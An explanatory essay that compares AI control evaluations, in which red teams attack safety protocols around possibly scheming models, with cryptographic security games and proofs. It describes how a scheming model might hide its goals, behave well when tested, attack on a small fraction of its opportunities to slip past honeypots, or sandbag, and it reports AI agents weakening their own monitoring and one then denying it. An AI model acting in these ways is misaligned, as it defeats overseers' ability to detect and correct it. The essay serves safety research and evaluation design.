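# AI Control Evaluations as Security Games

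## What is a control evaluation, and why is it run as a contest?

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model tried to cause them. Two groups of people run it as a contest. The blue team designs the safeguards, and the red team attacks them by making the model behave as a hostile one would. The safeguards are judged by the worst result the red team can force. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the approach in December 2023.

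In AI control research, a protocol is the full set of safeguards and procedures used with a model, including the model's permissions, the checks on its work and the steps that follow an alarm. Unlike most other safety tests, a control evaluation assesses the protocol, not whether the model itself is well-meaning.

### Alignment and control

A developer who worries about a powerful model can try to make it trustworthy, so that it has the goals the developer intended (alignment), or limit the harm it could do if it were untrustworthy (control). Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, treats the two as separate lines of defence, so that a hostile model causes a catastrophe only if both fail. The essay compares this with company security. A firm that is serious about security assumes that a few employees are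 working for someone else and limits the damage they can do, rather than trying to establish that every employee is honest.

A model may also be safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gave this in 2025 as the main reason to believe that the AI systems of the time posed no catastrophic risk. This reason applies less and less as models improve. Control is meant for the period once it no longer applies, when a model could cause a catastrophe if unrestrained but could not yet get around a careful developer's safeguards.

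Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show how these defences fit together by writing the risk as a product. "Scheming" here means, roughly, working against the developer in secret:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Alignment lowers the second factor and control lowers the third. A weak model may have a low first factor, or a low third one if it can scheme but is too limited to do harm. If nobody knows the second factor, the cautious course is to set it to one, treating the model as a schemer, and use a control evaluation to find out how small the third factor is. Balesni and colleagues warn that numbers put into the formula would very likely be miscalibrated, and they use it mainly to structure the reasoning.

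Some alignment researchers think control deserves only a supporting role. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Jan Leike answers no. Leike would still put monitors around models, since they are cheap and may add some margin of safety, but doubts that anyone can tell how large that margin is without a better understanding of how to elicit a model's full abilities in a test. The post concludes that it is better to build a trustworthy model than to try to contain a dangerous one.

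The disagreement is narrower than that line suggests, because Shlegeris and Greenblatt also expect control to fail for sufficiently powerful models. They want to use it on the first models capable enough to speed up safety research, to get that research done before better alignment methods exist. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can trust the measurements in the meantime.

### Why ordinary tests say little about a schemer

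Balesni and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming model has goals that differ from those its developers intended, hides its goals and abilities from its overseers, and plans over many steps instead of just reacting. The goal can be anything, as long as the model has something to gain from concealment. Some earlier writers used the word only for a strategy that a model follows during training, but Balesni and colleagues also apply it to a model that develops such a strategy during deployment.

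Ordinary testing depends on behaviour in the test being a fair sample of behaviour afterwards. A thermometer meets this condition because it reads the same whether or not somebody is calibrating it. A scheming model may not, because it has every reason to behave well while its developers are deciding whether to release it. An honest model and a competent schemer are therefore both likely to produce clean test records, and more tests of the same kind would not help developers tell them apart.

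Testers can instead stage an opportunity to misbehave, known as a honeypot, and watch whether the model takes it. Balesni and colleagues give several reasons why a scheming model might still pass. It might suspect that the opportunity is fake, or think it is real but decide that the risk of getting caught is too high. It might also act on only a fraction of its opportunities, say one in 10,000. At that rate, a test with 1,000 honeypots would find nothing about nine times out of ten, while a million real opportunities after release would lead to around a hundred attacks.

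The forum post *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* notes that some model cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, already show models behaving somewhat better when they think they are being evaluated. The post does not count these models as active schemers, but an evaluator who took their scores at face value would think them slightly better behaved than they are.

A control evaluation avoids part of this problem by changing what it measures. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Control Evaluations* distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of what it tends to do, and tests of whether a protocol still works when the model tries to defeat it. Only the tests of tendency require judging the model's intentions. Shlegeris and Greenblatt regard the usual test for dangerous abilities as a special case of a control evaluation in which the developer has no safeguards. Their method still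 needs an accurate measure of ability, which a schemer could distort by underperforming on purpose, but they think this is easier to guard against than a convincing pretence of good character.

Assuming that a model is hostile is practical in 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that two AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" so far and says the cause may be benign, namely too much persistence with the task. A protocol has to cope with weakened monitoring whatever the cause.

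### How the contest runs

A company that wants a new model to do much of its software engineering first has to decide whether to treat the model as a possible schemer. The only way Shlegeris and Greenblatt currently know to rule out scheming with confidence is to show that the model isn't capable enough to scheme. The company therefore classes any model that does well on the relevant capability tests as untrusted, however well it behaves. The company also has to name the outcomes it considers unacceptable. A common example is the model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company's control.

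The blue team must then choose a protocol and stop changing it before the attack begins, so that the result applies to a specific protocol.

Next, the red team studies the protocol and writes an attack policy, which is the behaviour it gives the model to imitate a schemer. The imitation is necessary because evaluators can't obtain a real schemer on demand, and the model they have may be honest. The red team may train the model to carry out the attack well. The red team also has advantages that a real schemer would probably lack. It knows the safeguards, can spend weeks planning, and can try again when an attack fails, whereas a model that is caught may never get a second chance. If the red team still fails, a real schemer would presumably fail too. This inference holds only if the red team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks, which is far from certain for very capable models.

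The evaluators now have the model work through a set of tasks under the protocol while following the attack policy, and they record how often an unacceptable outcome occurs. They also record usefulness, meaning how much of the model's legitimate work still gets done under the protocol, because otherwise the blue team could win every time by blocking everything the model does. Extra checks cost money and slow the work down, so a developer usually has to give up some usefulness for more safety. CeSIA describes how researchers can chart the best available combinations of the two. A developer might set a limit in advance, such as a chance of less than 0.1% that the model steals data at any time during its use.

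A single round gives little evidence that a protocol is safe, so the red team tries other attack policies, the blue team fixes the weaknesses they expose, and the teams test the revised protocol again. The protocol's safety score is its score against the most damaging attack, however well it did against the others.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt count it as a win for the blue team if the protocol catches the model in the act before a catastrophe, so the blue team does not have to stop every attempt indefinitely. Catching the model would give the developer hard evidence of a serious problem and a much stronger case for shutting the model down. If a control evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Shlegeris and Greenblatt would guess that the true chance was more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might have gone wrong.

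### Worst cases and referees

Most tests of AI models report an average, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. An average is a sensible summary when failures are random, but a poor one when an opponent can choose them. For example, a fence with a one-metre gap in every kilometre is 99.9% intact, but an intruder can still get in by walking along it to a gap.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on commercial nuclear power plants since 1991, alongside its regular security inspections, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. These tests start from a document called the design basis threat, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, specifies the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel.

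NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes how these exercises are run. Inspectors first play through attacks on a mock-up of the site to look for weaknesses in the defence plan, then use what they learn to design several commando-style raids. In each raid, a mock adversary force tries to reach the safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One set of guards tries to stop the raid while another stays on duty to protect the real plant.

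Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the regulator, reviews the early results in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998 the programme had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman puts the failure rate in recent years at about five to ten percent.

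Like a mock raid on a guarded site, a control evaluation has a plan of defence, a trained opponent and an outcome that the defenders must prevent. The main difference is that raiders come from outside the site, whereas the AI model under suspicion is also doing the work and needs some access to valuable things to do it.

Both contests need someone to decide which attacks are fair, because passing against a feeble attack means nothing and no defence can pass if the attackers may assume any power they like. Balesni and colleagues give this task to a judge. The red team proposes a safety property it expects to violate, an attack, and a way of testing for the violation. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge rules on whether the violation would be serious, the test good and the attack fair, and afterwards weighs the evidence. The process ends when the red team has no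 more proposals the judge will accept, although the red team can reopen it after release. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* suggests a similar referee, a "green team" that can veto attacks beyond the abilities the two sides have agreed to assume.

A judge can only rule on the attacks that the red team presents, and a red team that wants the product released has a reason not to search thoroughly. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying red team members according to the flaws they find, making sure they own no stock in the company, or bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. They describe how to set the right incentives as an open problem.

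The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced this problem for decades. Before September 2001, the mock attackers often included security officers from the plant under attack. The NRC later trained a separate force to its own standards, required a clear separation between attackers and guards, and had military advisers assess the attackers' performance. It is now giving up some of this control. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commission's decision in April to stop running the exercises after the current three-year cycle and instead observe ones that the plants run themselves. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, as saying that plants know their own buildings best and will make the attacks more realistic. The NRC will still pick the target, and its *Realizing Efficiencies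 in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios. But it will stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom expects to shift attention from winning to learning.

Lyman sees a conflict of interest, and recalls that the official who led the early tests dismissed a similar industry plan as rubber-stamping. Groom has a point that a red team is stronger when it knows the building. But a plant that organises the attack on itself also has a reason to go easy, and the public is unlikely to notice because the law protects details of the exercises from disclosure.

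When an AI developer writes the protocol, employs the red team and keeps the results private, outsiders can only decide whether to trust the developer. Cryptographers define security through similar contests, but they can often provide a mathematical proof that any competent reader can check line by line. Could a control evaluation also become an argument that outsiders can check?

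## How does cryptography turn security into a game with a checkable proof?

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers had no such proofs. A designer published a cipher, other people tried to break it, and surviving a few years of attacks counted as a sort of validation, as Pointcheval recalls in *Provable Security for Public Key Schemes* (2005). But nobody could tell how hard the attackers had tried. Some schemes attracted little study for years and were broken once people examined them. The Chor-Rivest cryptosystem lasted almost 15 years before Serge Vaudenay broke it completely.

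Cryptographers also had no agreed definition of a break. For example, it was unclear whether a cipher had failed if an eavesdropper couldn't read a message but could tell that it was the same as yesterday's. In Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable*, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare finds it amazing that people used ciphers for 2,000 years without seriously asking what it means to break one. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption scheme, adds that security is hard to define because it is often a negative property, meaning that the designer has to show that somebody else can't do something.

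Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley, supplied a definition of security in 1982. They started from a weakness in public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key decrypt it. RSA and similar schemes relied on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to undo without secret information. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* compares encrypting a message this way to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Strangers may not recognise the person, but close friends will, and anybody can see the person's height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to undo for random numbers might be easy to undo for English sentences, and facts about a message might leak even if the whole message does not. Goldwasser and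 Micali wanted people to be able to play poker over the telephone, where leaking the suit of one card would spoil the game.

Their definition covers every leak of this kind. If an easily checked yes-or-no property of messages holds with probability p, where p is at least one half, an adversary (anyone or anything attacking the scheme) can be right with probability p by always answering "yes" without looking at the encrypted message. If looking at it raises the probability of being right above p + ε, the adversary has what Goldwasser and Micali call an ε advantage. A scheme is secure if no feasible adversary gets a non-negligible advantage for any such property.

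No trapdoor function can meet this standard on its own. For example, anyone can see whether the encrypted message is an even number, and this reveals a fact about the original message. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has many possible encryptions. They then proved that breaking their scheme was as hard as a long-standing problem in number theory. The problem is to recognise which numbers are squares modulo N (remainders of squares after division by N) without knowing the factors of N. Gauss discussed it in 1801, and nobody had found a fast way to solve it.

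In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) credits this work with turning cryptography from an art into a science, but acknowledges in a footnote that others were working on similar ideas at nearly the same time. Rogaway estimates that about half of the papers at the field's top conferences in 2004 followed the same pattern of defining a goal, building a scheme and proving that the scheme meets the definition.

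### The parts of a definition

Cryptographers define what "secure" means for a system using a security game, a precisely specified contest between an adversary and the system. An honest program called the challenger runs the system and answers the adversary's requests.

Rogaway begins the definition of such a game with the syntax, which specifies what type of object the designer is trying to make. The definition must also state what the adversary may do and what counts as winning. Finally, it needs a number, called the advantage, that measures how much better the adversary does than it would by chance or against an ideal system.

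Rogaway's first example is the pseudorandom generator, a method for stretching a short random string, the seed, into a longer string meant to look random. Its syntax is a function G that takes n bits and returns N bits, where N is larger than n. The syntax doesn't require the output to look random, so a function that takes a 100-bit seed and always returns 200 zeros qualifies as a pseudorandom generator, although a useless one. Rogaway accepts this deliberately, because an object must be defined before anyone can say how good it is.

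The quality of a generator comes from a contest with a distinguisher D, a program that can press a button to get a string and may press it as often as it likes. There are two versions of the contest:

- In Game 1, each press picks a new random seed s and returns G(s).
- In Game 0, each press returns N truly random bits.

D does not know which game it is in. It outputs 1 if it thinks the strings came from the generator and 0 if it thinks they were random. Its advantage is

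Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 0]

The subtraction removes credit for guessing. A distinguisher that always outputs 1 is right every time in Game 1, but its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0.

Against the generator that returns 200 zeros, D can press the button once and output 1 if it gets 200 zeros. In Game 1, D always outputs 1. In Game 0, it outputs 1 only if all 200 random bits are zero, which has probability 2^−200. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−200, just below the maximum of 1.

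A generator is good only if every feasible distinguisher fails against it, including those nobody has thought of, so one successful distinguisher is enough to show that it is bad. An older style of definition might have listed specific statistical tests, such as whether zeros and ones are equally common, whereas the game covers any test that a feasible program could run.

Other goals have a more obvious win condition, the exact event that counts as success for the adversary. For a digital signature, the adversary wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the owner never signed. Evans, McKague and Stebila (2025) point out in *ProofFrog* that such contests also fit the two-game pattern. One game checks whether the adversary has won and the other always returns "no", so the adversary can tell them apart only by winning.

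Definitions often give the adversary more power than a real attacker would have. In the standard game for block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of fixed length, the adversary may ask for the encryption of any block it likes. Rogaway defends this because good ciphers such as AES, the standard block cipher in web browsers and cash machines, seem to withstand even this attack, and because designers find it easy to build other things on such a strong guarantee.

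### Asymptotic and concrete security

Every generator loses to some distinguisher. D can request one string, run G on every possible seed and output 1 if any seed produces that string. Its advantage is at least 1 − 2^(n−N), which for a 100-bit seed and a 200-bit output is 1 − 2^−100. But trying all 2^100 seeds at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A useful security claim therefore has to specify an adversary class, the set of attackers it covers.

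Cryptographers traditionally define security asymptotically, by considering what happens as a security parameter n, such as the length of the seed, grows. An adversary is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial, it is smaller than one divided by that polynomial once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. A scheme is secure if every feasible adversary has only a negligible advantage.

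An asymptotic definition gives a yes-or-no answer about security, but only for sufficiently long keys. A scheme can satisfy the definition and still be easy to break at the key length people actually use.

A concrete security theorem bounds the advantage of an adversary that runs for a given time and makes a given number of requests. The theorem does not classify a scheme as secure or insecure, so users decide whether the bound is small enough for them. Bellare and Rogaway popularised this approach. It suits ciphers such as AES, which rarely have a natural parameter that could grow without limit.

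Rogaway thinks the early preference for asymptotics did lasting damage, because practitioners found the language alien and the resulting schemes slow. Theorists and practitioners went to separate conferences and ignored each other. By the time Rogaway wrote *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016), the association of security proofs with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs was out of date. Asymptotic and concrete approaches also differ less in their mathematics than in their culture, since an asymptotic proof usually contains a concrete bound that an experienced reader can extract.

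### A complete proof

ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme from the 1980s, has a security proof short enough to give in full. The version here follows *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004), a tutorial on this style of proof.

The scheme works in a group, which here means a finite set of numbers whose products and quotients stay in the set. The group has a prime number q of elements and a generator γ, a number whose powers include every element. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16, 18} with multiplication modulo 23 has q = 11 elements, and γ = 2 generates them all.

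The receiver picks a random exponent x from 0 to q − 1, keeps it secret and publishes α = γ^x. To encrypt a message m, which must be a member of the group, the sender picks a random exponent y and computes

β = γ^y, δ = α^y, ζ = δ · m

The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (β, ζ). The sender uses δ as a mask for the message and then throws it away. Because β^x and α^y both equal γ^(xy), the receiver can rebuild the mask as β^x and recover the message m = ζ / β^x.

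In the toy group, suppose x = 3 and y = 4. The receiver publishes α = 2³ = 8. The sender computes β = 2⁴ = 16 and δ = 8⁴, which is 2 modulo 23, then multiplies the message m = 9 by δ to get ζ = 18. The receiver computes 16³, which is also 2 modulo 23, and divides 18 by 2 to get 9. An eavesdropper sees 8, 16 and 18 and could try all eleven possible exponents, so real systems use enormous groups.

ElGamal's security goal is semantic security, which roughly means that a ciphertext reveals nothing useful about the message. The game for it has four steps:

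1. The challenger generates the keys and gives the public key to the adversary, A.
2. A chooses two messages, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b (0 or 1), encrypts m_b and gives A the ciphertext.
4. A outputs a guess, b̂.

A random guess is right half the time, so A's advantage is |Pr[b̂ = b] − 1/2|. The test is demanding for the scheme because A chooses the two messages and needs only one small clue about which one the scheme encrypted.

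The proof rests on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption. It concerns two kinds of triple:

(γ^x, γ^y, γ^(xy)) and (γ^x, γ^y, γ^z)

Here x, y and z are independent random exponents. In the first kind, the third entry depends on the other two, while in the second it is a random member of the group. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart with more than a negligible advantage.

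**Game 0** is the semantic security game for ElGamal encryption, played against an efficient adversary A. Let S0 be the event that A guesses correctly. A's advantage is |Pr[S0] − 1/2|, and the aim is to show that it is negligible.

**Game 1** is the same except that the challenger picks a fresh random exponent z and uses δ = γ^z as the mask instead of δ = α^y. Let S1 be the event that A guesses correctly in this game.

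In Game 1, the mask δ is a uniformly random member of the group, independent of everything else A sees. In the toy group, each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be δ, so each is equally likely to be ζ, whichever message the coin selected. The ciphertext therefore carries no information about b, and Pr[S1] = 1/2 exactly, however much computing power A has.

The remaining task is to show that A does about equally well in the two games. Suppose it did not. Shoup then builds a distinguisher D that uses A to attack the DDH assumption. Given a triple (α, β, δ) of unknown kind, D does the following:

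1. It gives α to A as the public key and receives m0 and m1.
2. It tosses a coin to get b and computes ζ = δ · m_b.
3. It gives A the ciphertext (β, ζ) and receives the guess b̂.
4. It outputs 1 if b̂ = b, and 0 otherwise.

If the triple is of the first kind, everything that A sees has exactly the same distribution as in Game 0, so D outputs 1 with probability Pr[S0]. If the triple is of the second kind, A is in Game 1 and D outputs 1 with probability Pr[S1]. D's advantage at telling the triples apart, written ε_ddh, is therefore |Pr[S0] − Pr[S1]|. Since Pr[S1] = 1/2,

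|Pr[S0] − 1/2| = ε_ddh

The left side is A's advantage against ElGamal. The right side is the advantage of an efficient algorithm against the DDH problem, which is negligible by assumption. This completes the proof.

This type of argument, called a reduction, shows that any successful attacker could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard. If some program guessed right 60% of the time against ElGamal, D could use it to tell the triples apart with an advantage of 0.1, with a few extra multiplications. This works regardless of how the program makes its guesses. D also doesn't have or need the secret key, because nothing in the game requires decryption.

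### Three kinds of hop

The step from Game 0 to Game 1 is a game hop, a small change to the game with a bound on how much it alters the adversary's chance of winning. Harder proofs need a chain of hops that ends in a game where the chance of winning is easy to calculate. In Shoup's experience, three kinds of hop are enough.

The ElGamal proof uses a hop based on indistinguishability. It swaps one ingredient for another and shows that any adversary who noticed the swap would break an assumption. A bridging step rewrites the game in an equivalent form to make the next hop easier to follow, so the chance of winning stays exactly the same.

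In a hop based on a failure event, the two games run identically unless the failure event F happens. The bound for this hop comes from a fact that Shoup calls trivial, but cryptographers use it so often that it has a name.

**Difference Lemma.** Let U, V and F be events in the same probability space. If "U happens and F does not" is the same event as "V happens and F does not", then |Pr[U] − Pr[V]| ≤ Pr[F].

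**Proof.** Split each probability according to whether F happens:

Pr[U] = Pr[U and F] + Pr[U and not F]

Pr[V] = Pr[V and F] + Pr[V and not F]

The last terms on the two lines are equal by assumption, so they cancel when one subtracts the second line from the first. This leaves |Pr[U] − Pr[V]| = |Pr[U and F] − Pr[V and F]|. Both of these probabilities lie between 0 and Pr[F], so they can't differ by more than Pr[F]. ∎

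In a proof, U and V are the events that the adversary wins in the two neighbouring games. It is then enough to show that F is unlikely.

Shoup illustrates the lemma with a box that takes a string of ℓ bits as input and returns a string of ℓ bits. The box contains either a random permutation, which never returns the same output for two different inputs, or a random function, which may. An adversary submits q different inputs and tries to work out which one the box contains.

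Game 0 uses the permutation. In Game 1, Shoup replaces it with a gnome who makes up the answers as the questions come in. The gnome picks a random string each time and, if he has already used that string, picks again from the unused ones. Nobody outside the box could notice any difference, so this is a bridging step. In Game 2, the gnome no longer checks for repeats, which makes the box a random function.

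Games 1 and 2 run identically unless two of the gnome's random strings coincide, and this is the failure event F. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs of strings, and each pair coincides with probability 2^−ℓ. Adding these up gives

Pr[F] ≤ (q²/2) · 2^−ℓ

By the Difference Lemma, the adversary's advantage is no larger than this. AES works on 128-bit blocks, so ℓ = 128. With 2^40 questions, about a trillion, the bound is 2^−49, or less than one in 500 trillion. With 2^64 questions it rises to one half and gives little assurance. This is an example of concrete security, and it needs no assumption about hard problems because the proof uses only counting.

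The bound for the whole chain is the sum of the bounds for its hops. Shoup also treats a variant of ElGamal that hashes the mask before using it, so that the scheme can encrypt ordinary bit strings. The proof has one more hop and one more assumption, that the hashed mask looks random. The final bound is ε_ddh + ε_es, where ε_es is the advantage of an efficient algorithm against the added assumption.

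### What a referee checks

A referee of such a proof starts at the two ends. The first game must be the agreed definition of security applied to the actual scheme, and the chance of winning the last game must be what the author says it is. The checks in between depend on the kind of hop:

| Kind of hop | What the referee checks | What the hop adds to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging step | The two games behave identically for every adversary | Nothing |
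| Indistinguishability | The distinguisher reproduces one game or the other exactly, depending on its input, and is efficient | The advantage against the stated assumption |
| Failure event | The games agree whenever F does not happen, and the bound on Pr[F] is right | Pr[F] |

Finally, the referee adds up the reduction's overhead. These checks require no skill at breaking ciphers. The referee also does not need to search for attacks, because the reduction covers every attacker in the class.

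Much of the checking is routine enough for a computer. Nowak (2007), in *A Framework for Game-Based Security Proofs*, used a program to check the security proofs of ElGamal and its hashed version. Checking by computer is also stricter than checking by hand. Shoup's ElGamal proof, for example, has only Games 0 and 1 but refers at one point to "Game 2", a slip that a human reader mentally corrects.

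Evans and colleagues' tool, ProofFrog, checks a proof hop by hop. It accepts a hop based on indistinguishability only if both games use the same reduction and differ only in which side of a security definition the reduction is connected to. That definition must also appear in the author's list of assumptions, with identical parameters. For any other hop, ProofFrog tries to rewrite the code of the two games into a standard form and accepts the hop only if the results match.

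One example in Stebila (2026), *ProofFrog EasyCrypt*, uses a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed to build one that triples it. The new generator runs G on the seed, keeps the first half of the output, and runs G again on the second half. The security proof has five hops. Three are bridging steps and add nothing to the distinguisher's advantage. The other two each replace an output of G with random bits and add at most ε, the bound on any feasible distinguisher's advantage against G. Any feasible distinguisher's advantage against the new generator is therefore at most 2ε.

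Because the checks do not depend on who wrote the proof, AI models can write proofs too. *Two proof tools for pen-and-paper cryptographers* (Stebila, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to help write proofs for a draft internet specification that combines traditional methods of agreeing on secret keys with methods meant to resist quantum computers. Claude drafted the descriptions of the schemes, and Stebila reviewed and edited them along with the security definitions. Claude then worked out most of the sequences of games and the reductions, and Stebila reviewed the theorem statements at the end. The work took about 20 hours, including extensions to ProofFrog, and produced 44 machine-checked proofs. Stebila put the human effort into the definitions and theorem statements because a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is the one people need.

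### What stays on trust

Damgård argues in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that the phrase "provable security" overstates what is proved. The ElGamal proof shows that ElGamal is at least as hard to break as the DDH problem is to solve, but nobody knows how to prove that DDH is hard. A referee can check that the author names the assumption and uses it correctly, but confidence in the assumption itself still comes from the failure of clever people to refute it. The proof lets them concentrate on a few simple problems instead of examining each new scheme from scratch. This works only if the assumption is simple and well studied, and Damgård warns that a careless author can end up proving little more than that a system is secure if it is secure.

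How much a proof guarantees also depends on how efficient the reduction is. Suppose the reduction turns any attack that takes T steps into a way of solving the hard problem in f(T) steps. In a tight reduction, f(T) is about the same as T, so if the problem needs 2^80 steps, any attack needs about that many too. But if f(T) = T², the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The scheme may be much stronger than the proof guarantees.

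Damgård argues that even a loose reduction is valuable because it rules out shortcuts, which break a system without solving the hard problem it is based on. In his experience, design errors usually allow exactly this kind of attack. For example, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with RSA, by exploiting error messages that the decryption program sent back, without solving the RSA problem. A reduction from the RSA problem to breaking PKCS#1 in this setting would have turned any efficient attack into an efficient way to solve the RSA problem, so no such shortcut could have existed unless RSA itself was weak.

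A reduction protects only against the attacks that the game allows. In the semantic security game, the adversary cannot alter a ciphertext and see what the receiver does with it. In the toy ElGamal example, anyone who doubles ζ from 18 to 36 (which is 13 modulo 23) creates a valid ciphertext that decrypts to 18, twice the original message. This would be a serious flaw if the message were a payment, but it does not contradict the proof. The usual game also does not cover an attacker who measures radiation from the decryption equipment, although cryptographers have developed other models that do.

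Choosing the right game is difficult even for experts. In the 1990s Bellare and Rogaway published a definition for protocols that distribute secret keys. Charles Rackoff soon found that a protocol could satisfy it and still be insecure in some applications. The problem arose because the definition required the adversary to make its decisive test at the end of the game, and removing that requirement solved it. Rogaway suspects that first attempts at a complex definition usually contain poor choices or bugs.

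Referees can also miss errors, and cryptographers have published proofs that turned out to be wrong. Checking proofs by machine reduces that risk, but readers must then trust the checking program too. For ProofFrog, Stebila lists about 82 rewriting rules among the things to trust, and none has been formally proved correct. Stebila is therefore translating proofs into the language of EasyCrypt, an older tool that gives more assurance but is harder to use. The proof about tripling a seed grows from 54 lines to 1,662 in translation. So far Stebila can translate 31 of the 82 rules.

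### Definitions without proofs

Definitions can be useful even when nobody proves anything. Rogaway's main example is authenticated encryption, which should keep a message private and let the receiver detect forgeries. Practitioners had wanted both properties for decades, and cryptographers had a separate definition for each. There are several ways to combine the two, and some do not work, though it had seemed obvious that a designer could just do both. Nobody could say what it meant for a combination to work until a definition appeared in 2000.

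In the definition Rogaway presents, the adversary plays two games. In the privacy game, it must tell real ciphertexts from random strings. In the authenticity game, it must produce a new ciphertext that the receiver would accept. In both, it can first obtain encryptions of messages it chooses.

In the summer of 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed dual counter mode, a fast method for authenticated encryption, through the federal standards institute NIST. The agency had spent 18 months on it, according to the mailing-list message *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours* (Barreto, 2001). Rogaway read the specification, broke the scheme in less than a day and told NIST privately. Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner broke it independently. *Re* (Wagner, 2001), a reply posted about a week later, summarises their findings that the method failed at both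 secrecy and integrity and did not seem worth repairing.

Rogaway says the outsiders knew the definition, which the NSA's experts did not. The scheme's failure was "pretty obvious" to somebody who understood the two contests. The definition specified what attackers were allowed to do and what they had to achieve, so they could look for a sequence of permitted moves that led to a win. In *The Rise of Authenticated Encryption*, Rogaway (2018) still cites this case as evidence that definitions help people see attacks.

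The history in that talk also complicates the explanation. Gligor and Donescu proposed their own authenticated encryption scheme in 1999, before the definition existed, and other cryptographers, including Wagner, promptly broke it. So a skilled attacker could break a scheme without the definition, and Rogaway, Wagner and their colleagues were very skilled. The definition probably made more difference to designers, who could now see what their schemes had to withstand before publishing them. In Rogaway's experience, the first person to define a complicated goal usually then breaks every existing protocol for it without much effort.

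## What does a control evaluation borrow from the security game, and what does its score mean?

A control evaluation has nearly all the parts of a security game, but no proof that covers the attackers nobody tried. The parts correspond as follows:

| Part | Security game in cryptography | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A scheme, such as ElGamal encryption | A protocol, including its human reviewers and procedures |
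| Adversary | Every program in a stated class | The attack policies that the red team writes |
| Access | The requests that the challenger will answer | Full knowledge of the protocol and the type of work, but not of the particular test tasks |
| Win condition | An exact event, such as a forged signature | An unacceptable outcome, or a harmless substitute for one |
| Score | A limit on the advantage of every adversary in the class | How often the protocol stays safe under the most damaging attack tried |
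| Order of moves | The designer publishes the scheme, then the adversary attacks | The blue team fixes the protocol, then the red team attacks |

Control evaluations and security games differ most in their adversaries, because a red team has to write its attackers one at a time. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains that in control research the red team plans the attack, but the model has to carry it out alone, on tasks the red team has not seen.

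Without this division, the blue team would have little chance of succeeding. When a model does complicated work, there may well be some output that would cause a disaster and still pass every check. If evaluators assumed the model could always find that output, the protocol would score zero. Redwood Research instead measures how often the model succeeds. The skill of a particular model limits the adversary in a control evaluation, much as computing time limits a cryptographer's adversary.

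Control evaluators also have no standard list of what an attacker may do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore expects them to justify which powers they give each team and which models they trust. In *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk from the control team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Korbak (2025) lets the red team ask for test tasks that suit its attack. Otherwise, a hostile model could look safe because it never got a real opportunity to do harm.

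A cipher runs the same code in the game as in real use, but evaluators usually test a control protocol outside the environment where the company will use it. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) point out in *Simulated Control Evaluations* that developers typically use purpose-built test environments, while in real use the opportunities for harm depend on the company's own software and tasks. The win condition is often a substitute too. The model may have to smuggle out dummy data, for example, instead of real secrets. For some harms, no one could write a win condition into a test.

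### Why the attacker moves second

Cryptographers assume that the adversary knows a system's design before attacking it, as the red team does in a control evaluation. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century, holds that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) repeats a version attributed to the NSA, that designers should assume the first unit of every new device goes straight to the Kremlin.

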